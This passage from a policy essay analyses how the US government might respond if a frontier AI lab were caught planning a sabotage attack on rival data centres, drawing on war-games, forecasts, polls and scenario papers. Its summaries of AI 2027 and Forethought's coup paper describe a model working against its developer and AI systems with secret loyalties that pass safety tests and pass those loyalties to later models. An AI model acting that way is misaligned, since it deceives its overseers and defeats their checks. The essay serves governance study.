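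If the exposed plan had a domestic target, the lab's former employees would fare worst, but its competitors would hire almost anyone qualified to check whether their own systems were safe. A plan with a foreign target might carry less stigma in Washington, but if the government wanted the capability for itself, it would prefer engineers who would keep quiet about it to researchers who objected to such weapons on principle.

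The contingency memo could do the most damage to safety researchers' influence relative to its seriousness. It would give their critics a scandal and quotations to use against them. Officials would have a reason to distrust people with similar views, but no new need for their help, because there would be no attack to investigate or dangerous model to examine.

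## Who would control frontier development afterwards

Owning part of a company is neither necessary nor sufficient for a government to control it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that forced it to withdraw two models. The US government was by then Intel's largest shareholder, but it had no right to see the company's internal information.

After an exposure, ownership of the lab would matter less than who held its models, who could use its computers, who employed its researchers and who decided what to train and release. These four kinds of control could end up with different people.

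### Four possible outcomes

The lab might survive under outside monitors. Its shareholders would keep the company and most of the staff would keep their jobs, while the government took custody of the attack model and the monitors watched the rest. Britain did roughly this to Rhodes's company after the Jameson Raid. The monitors' power would depend on the settlement and would probably be temporary, because corporate monitorships in the United States usually last about three years. After that, the lab would be bound only by any licensing law Congress had passed in the meantime.

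Competitors might instead quickly absorb the lab's people and computers. When OpenAI's staff threatened to leave over Altman's removal in November 2023, they already had job offers from Microsoft. Four months later Microsoft hired most of the staff of another lab, Inflection AI, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly to license its models. Inflection's investors still owned the company but had lost the people who made it valuable. California also voids most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

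The computers could move to other companies almost as easily, because labs rent much of their computing power. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) reports that Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by November 2024 and become its "primary cloud and training partner". If an exposed lab stopped paying its bills, a cloud company could rent the same machines to someone else. The domestic-target plan could end with the intended victims dividing the attacker's staff and data centres among themselves. Frontier development would then stay private, with fewer companies doing it.

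In the third outcome, the state runs a central project. An agency would hold the models and either employ the researchers or hire a company that did. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests that the government might use the DPA to claim so much computing power that nobody else could do a frontier training run. The paper adds that the legality of this is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. The other labs would keep their owners but could no longer compete. Claiming the computing power would cost much less than compensating every lab's shareholders, but it would not secure the staff, because the government can't force individual researchers to keep working, even though it can order a company to deliver a product.

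A harsh response could also push frontier development abroad or into open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Researchers who are not US citizens would probably leave first. Grogan writes that by early 2026 most of the leading open reasoning models came from Chinese institutions, which US restrictions on American labs would not slow down. An angry employee could also publish the exposed lab's weights, and no government could recall every copy. Moving the computers would take much longer, since a new site needs thousands of export-controlled chips and a lot of electricity.

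| Outcome | Models | Computing power | Staff | Release decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab survives under monitors | Lab keeps most; government holds the attack model | Lab | Lab, with new leaders | Lab, within its settlement and any licensing law |
| Competitors absorb the lab | Buyers, if officials allow a sale | Competitors and cloud companies | Competitors | Each remaining company |
| State runs a central project | Government | Government, through purchases or priority orders | Government or its contractors; some leave | President or an agency |
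| Work moves abroad or to open models | Foreign labs, and anyone with a copy | Foreign owners, and anyone who can rent chips | Foreign labs and scattered groups | Foreign governments, or nobody |

The outcome would probably be a mixture. A lab could survive under monitors, lose a third of its researchers to competitors and hand one model to the NSA in the same month. The government would find it easiest to take the models, because it can copy them.

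### What the government has gained by buying shares

The Trump administration has bought stakes in enough companies to provide a fair test of how much control shares give a government. *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) reports that the federal government owned stakes in 40 companies by November 2026. Observer puts the total since January 2025 at $30.8 billion across 49 deals, some of which are not ordinary shareholdings.

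In the first deal, the government got 433 million Intel shares for $8.9 billion. According to Klaassen, much of this money was grants that Intel had already been promised under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support chipmaking. Observer reports that the government agreed to vote with Intel's board. This means it can't use its votes to replace the board, so Klaassen's description of the stakes as "bids for control" doesn't fit Intel's formal terms very well.

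The Washington Times (2025) reports that Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign before the government owned any shares in the company. The two men then met, the government got its stake, and Tan kept his job. Trump already had influence over who ran Intel, and the shares don't seem to have added much to it.

A different kind of share, called a golden share, gives the government far more power. The US government received one when Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025. It carries no claim on the company's profits, but it lets the government veto decisions such as closing plants or moving the headquarters. Three months after the sale, U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois after the commerce secretary reportedly threatened to use the veto.

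A golden share in an exposed lab could give the government a veto over large training runs, internal use of dangerous models and the choice of chief executive. Employ America's *Evaluating a new tool* proposes four questions to ask before the government takes equity: whether it has legal authority, whether it has a clear purpose, whether another tool would serve that purpose better, and whether it has planned how to exit. Ordinary shares in an exposed lab would probably fail on the third question, because a government worried about a secret attack needs access to computing logs and staff, and a court order or settlement can provide that without any investment.

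### The June 2026 talks about owning AI companies

Trump raised the idea of public stakes in AI labs for a different reason. On 5 June 2026 he told reporters that the American public could become "a partner with the companies" (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). Officials had reportedly been discussing this with Sam Altman for over a year. Under the plan being discussed, OpenAI would donate shares to a government fund so that Americans could share in the profits. According to one report, the returns could pay households a dividend. The details were still changing, and nobody had announced how large the stakes would be.

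Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed earlier that week that the government take 50% of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Trump said he and Sanders "aren't that far apart" on economics. Sanders introduced his American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act the same month and valued the fund at roughly $7 trillion, according to The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half*.

The government does not appear to have taken a stake in any frontier lab by the end of November. The White House Accord in September did not include a demand for shares. Sanders's bill had little chance in a Republican Congress, but the Democratic majorities that take over in January 2027 may be more interested.

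Public ownership of this kind might protect an exposed lab. If millions of households received a dividend from the lab's profits, a president would hesitate to do anything that destroyed its share price. If the government held its stake on Intel's terms, it would also be no more likely than any other investor to discover the plan. Amazon's chief executive reportedly took his worries about Fable 5 to the White House in June, although Amazon was one of Anthropic's largest investors. This suggests that even a very large private stake may not let an investor resolve a dispute over a model without going outside the company.

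### What players chose in exercises

Researchers have run many games about governments and advanced AI. The ones below can show what people choose to do when they play a president's advisers, although none starts with a lab exposed while planning a pivotal act.

In Intelligence Rising, teams playing governments and leading AI companies choose policies and decide which technologies to develop, and facilitators work out the consequences. After 43 games over four years, the facilitators reported that players often negotiated international agreements that proved fragile, that cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and that sudden crises could change the direction of a game. The facilitators relied on their own observations and did not publish how often players nationalised companies. The design also favours some outcomes, because a game with a few large teams racing towards very powerful AI leaves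 little room for scattered open-model developers. The games therefore rarely test the fourth outcome fairly.

RAND, a research organisation that often works for the US government, has run hundreds of "Day After" games about crises caused by advanced AI, according to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*. The participants act as senior officials in a discussion led by someone playing the national security adviser, then recommend what the president should do.

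The most relevant exercise is Two Moonshots, which Predd, Chessen and Smith ran six times (*Infinite Potential*, 2025). Participants first learn that China's Communist Party has approved a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks for direct government support.

Participants mostly discussed how to help. They often favoured investment and looser energy regulation, and considered giving labs access to classified data. They also wanted the government to be able to check the company's claims independently, and a framework for working with labs as the technology improved. In their summary, Predd and colleagues do not report how many participants wanted the state to take over. A company that asks for help gives officials little reason to seize it. If the second message had revealed that the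 company was secretly preparing to attack Chinese data centres, participants might have spent the session discussing who should have custody of its model.

One finding does apply to an exposed lab. Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing normal government procedures. Those who worried more about threats to humanity were willing to give up some of the lead over China for an understanding with Beijing. Whether an administration merely disarmed the exposed lab or tried to use what the lab had built could therefore depend on its view of that advantage.

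RAND's other published games are further from the subject. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. Another *Infinite Potential* paper (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants about an AI-designed virus and the pandemic it caused. Neither covers what to do with a lab whose leaders planned to act alone. RAND's Girven describes the whole policy field as "still largely speculative" and makes the modest, reasonable claim that the exercises can give it structured feedback.

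### What scenario authors chose

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, includes a leak that resembles an exposure more closely. A whistleblower gives the *New York Times* an internal memo from OpenBrain, the fictional company that leads the field, showing that its newest model may be working against the company. The White House considers replacing the chief executive but drops the idea after employees protest. It expands its contract with OpenBrain and sets up an oversight committee of company leaders and government officials.

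The story then splits into two endings. In one, the committee decides to keep going and the AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, the committee slows down, and the president uses the DPA to shut down the AGI projects of the five leading American competitors and have most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%.

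In both endings of AI 2027, the government shares control of OpenBrain rather than buying it. The slowdown ending still concentrates American development in one project. A lab in OpenBrain's position would get much of what a pivotal act aims for, since the president would stop its domestic competitors for it. However, the leaked memo in the scenario was about a disobedient model, not the leaders' own plans. A president who had just learned that OpenBrain's leaders meant to sabotage their competitors would be unlikely to give them those competitors' computers.

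These results also depend on their starting assumptions. *AI 2027* assumes that a single company is well ahead and that the race with China is close, so a partnership between that company and the president looks natural. If five labs were at about the same level, the government could punish one and still have four suppliers. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* openly makes a similar assumption. Its five scenarios are built from two variables, how fast AI improves and whether its development is concentrated, so a reader can't treat concentration in them as a finding.

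### Forecasts of a government-led project

Anderson-Samways and Delaney, in *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, asked six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy to estimate the chance that a government-led project would build and acquire the first AI system that makes research on AI algorithms ten times faster. The estimates assumed that someone in the United States would build this system by the end of 2035.

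The average answer was 34%. The experts gave 40% and the forecasters 28%. Participants also gave ranges to express their uncertainty, which averaged 11% to 61%. They divided the 34% between five types of project:

| Type of government-led project | Probability |
|---|---|
| Several labs in a consortium led by the government | 14% |
| One private company under a voluntary contract | 9% |
| A government lab from start to finish | 4% |
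| A private project moved to a government lab partway through | 4% |
| A private company compelled by law | 3% |

The researchers call the fourth type nationalisation. It includes cases where officials move only the half-trained model to a government lab and leave the company alone, so the chance of the state taking over a whole company would be even lower. The two coercive types add up to 7%. The participants thought the government would prefer gentler methods, partly for ideological reasons and partly because it would need talented people from the private sector.

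Exposure would raise that 7% by giving officials a reason to coerce a particular lab. But even if the figure tripled, the chance that coercion would produce the first such system would be only about one in five. The participants also answered before the disputes of 2026, when the administration showed it was willing to threaten a lab it disagreed with.

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* counts a project as government-led only if the government both decides when training starts and stops and acquires the finished model. A president who received daily reports on a training run and could halt it would meet only the first condition, while a law requiring labs to share militarily important models would meet only the second. Much of what Cheng and Katzke call soft nationalisation would therefore not count, although several such measures together might. The remaining 66% could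 thus still include many forms of heavy government control.

The researchers also gave participants data on 35 past American innovations. The government had led 78% of megaprojects but 23% of historical AI developments. A simple model that treated all five groups of innovations as equally informative put the chance of a government-led project at 59%, with a range from 21% to 88%. Participants mostly ignored it, and the discussion barely changed their answers. They may have already thought carefully about the question, or the available evidence may be too weak to change anyone's mind. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a government project a 13% chance, though their question defined advanced AI differently.

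### What the public says about ownership

The most favourable poll for public ownership is a June 2026 survey of 1,690 American adults by the polling company Verasight. The Next Web reports that 69% supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public wealth fund. When the question linked the idea to Sanders, support fell only to 64%, according to TechRadar's *The fate of humanity must not be decided behind closed doors*.

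Describing partial nationalisation as a fund that pays people money makes it sound attractive, but leaves out whether officials should run the labs or decide which models to release. People seem to like the money at least as much as the shares. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports a July survey in which 1,000 adults chose from seven policies. The most popular, with 39.9%, was to tax AI companies and data centres and pay everyone a dividend. Only 8.7% wanted the government to do nothing.

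People's Policy Project's *Popularist Public Ownership* (2026) addresses control more directly. Its author, who supports public ownership, commissioned a September poll that asked only Democratic voters about "public ownership and operation" of several industries. Far more supported it for AI than opposed it, but support doesn't appear to have reached the majorities found for healthcare, the electrical grid and railways.

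Support for government stakes extends beyond the left. The Washington Times reports that in a survey on 22 August 2025, when Trump was announcing the Intel stake, 62% said the government "should have a stake" in companies that are part of national security and receive taxpayer support. That wording includes two good reasons to say yes, and not all frontier labs receive taxpayer support.

Voters also seem more worried about big technology companies than they used to be. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports that 52% now consider these companies the greater threat to the country's future, while 47% say big government is. In 2019, 35% were more concerned about the companies and 58% about the government.

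*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in an October 2026 Associated Press and NORC poll thought it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, and few thought either party had an advantage on the issue. Many people who want more state control might not want this president to exercise it.

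A president who seized a lab after exposing its plot would probably have strong public support at first, because the culprit would be a technology company and the danger would be easy to understand. That support might not last if the president then announced that the government was keeping the attack model.

### Arguments for a central project

The best practical argument for moving frontier development to a single government-run site is security. Hastings-Woodhouse cites RAND's finding that a company may need its own government's help to stop a determined foreign government from stealing its models. One site with military-grade protection is easier to defend than five corporate campuses. After a lab's plan was exposed, officials could add that insiders had proved as dangerous as foreign spies. But the government can help private labs with security without taking over their research, and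 a single site would be a more attractive target.

A central project would also end the race between American companies. Fear of that race is one reason people consider a pivotal act. If researchers found that the next model was too dangerous to train, the project could stop without the risk that a domestic competitor would go ahead.

The race with China might get worse, however. Anderson-Samways and Delaney warn that merely predicting an American government project too confidently could lead other countries to start their own. An actual project that began by taking a model meant for attacking Chinese data centres would alarm Beijing much more.

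Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a central project would be a good idea, but she sets out how to make one safer. She proposes a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to block the training of a new model. Engineers as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and a formal dissent channel would let staff raise concerns anonymously through a representative. The project would also prepare for insiders trying to seize power.

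Urgent warnings would go directly to the top of government. Her example is a system the US government set up in 1959 to send critical intelligence to the president. In its first year, it cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one.

Most of these safeguards need time to set up, and the board also needs an act of Congress. A project started in the week after an exposure would probably have neither, so officials would have the model before anyone had decided who could forbid them to use it.

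### Arguments against one

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) focuses on how a few people could use very powerful AI to seize power. Coups normally need many supporters, because even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants who might refuse an order. The paper predicts that AI that surpasses top human experts in weapons design, strategy and hacking will weaken this protection in three ways. Leaders could replace people with AI systems that obey only them. They could build AI systems with secret loyalties, which might pass safety tests and then train later systems to share those loyalties. Or they could keep the most capable models for themselves and use them to plan a takeover.

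Forethought considers the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely to try to seize power using AI. It thinks the risk is significantly higher if only one project is at the frontier. It advises governments not to centralise development unless that is necessary to reduce other risks, and to protect any central project against coups. It also recommends that the military buy AI from several suppliers, and that nobody be able to direct enough military AI systems to take power alone.

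Forethought's argument applies to both an exposed lab and the government that catches it. A company that could disable every competitor's computers might also be able to threaten the state, so the argument supports taking the attack model away from the company. But moving the model to a small group around the president would replace one narrow set of people with another, and the president, unlike a lab's chief executive, already commands the armed forces.

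R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Adam Thierer, opposes central control for economic reasons. Thierer rejects outright government ownership and the equity partnerships that Trump and OpenAI were discussing that week. He argues that markets show which ideas work because many companies try different things, whereas officials who co-owned AI systems would have to choose which companies to support and which technologies to develop. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

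His argument is strongest against a permanent takeover of the industry. It offers much less guidance on the first weeks after an exposure, when the government would be dealing with a company that had tried to end competition. Prosecuting the company's leaders under ordinary computer-crime law would fit his preference for general rules. He and Forethought would probably both prefer prosecution to a central project, though Forethought wants much closer government oversight of the remaining labs.

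Grogan suggests that a government could get what it wanted without a central project. Officials who hold a model's weights can run it themselves, and no company can withdraw it or change the conditions of use. He expects the military to develop AI separately from the commercial market for this reason. His wider claim that open models had already caught up with the frontier is contentious, but the point about weights doesn't depend on it. With a copy of the exposed lab's model, the state would have the capability while the lab and its competitors continued to operate.

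### Whether the state would end up with sole control

To gain the kind of control that the lab was seeking, the US government would have to obtain the lab's model, stop or absorb the other American labs, and hold back foreign labs and open-model developers. Exposure of the lab's plan would give the government a good reason to obtain the model, but not to take the other two steps.

If the plan targeted other American labs, the second step would be especially awkward. The government would be acting to protect those labs, so it would struggle to justify seizing their computers a month later on the grounds that another lab had planned to destroy them. Frontier development would probably remain spread among several labs, with one competitor weaker or gone.

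The foreign-target plan is more dangerous in this respect. If the government adopted it, it would have a tool for disabling the main competitors abroad and a strong reason to stop American labs from building defences that might leak to China. It could also demand the labs' computing power for the attack. This would be the most direct way for the government to go from punishing a lab for seeking sole control to having that control itself, and the public might not find out until after the attack.

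The government could also gain control more slowly, through a licensing law. Each company would keep its models, computers and staff, but one agency could stop any company's development work. On Forethought's account, this is less worrying than a central project because no single group would have exclusive access to the best models. An administration could still approve its friends' applications and delay everyone else's. Emil Michael's threat to use export controls against uncooperative labs suggests this isn't far-fetched.

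A democratic state has a better claim to this power than a company. Voters can remove a president, courts can block his orders and Congress can refuse him money, while almost nobody outside a lab can remove its leaders. But those checks would be weakest in the circumstances that favour co-option. The next election might be years away, and judges can't easily review a secret programme. They took months to decide even Anthropic's public dispute.

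Congress could reduce the danger by requiring officials to report any seized AI capability to the congressional intelligence committees within days, and by forbidding its use without approval from more than one agency. Forethought similarly advises sharing capabilities with several independent groups, although every extra copy of an attack model creates another chance to steal it. Some models might be so dangerous that the safest course would be to delete the weights after preserving the evidence a prosecutor needs. An intelligence agency without a comparable model would probably fight that decision.

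With the contingency memo, there would be no new capability for the state to seize. If officials seized the lab's ordinary models anyway, they would be doing so because of what its leaders had written, and the other labs would have good reason to fear the same treatment.
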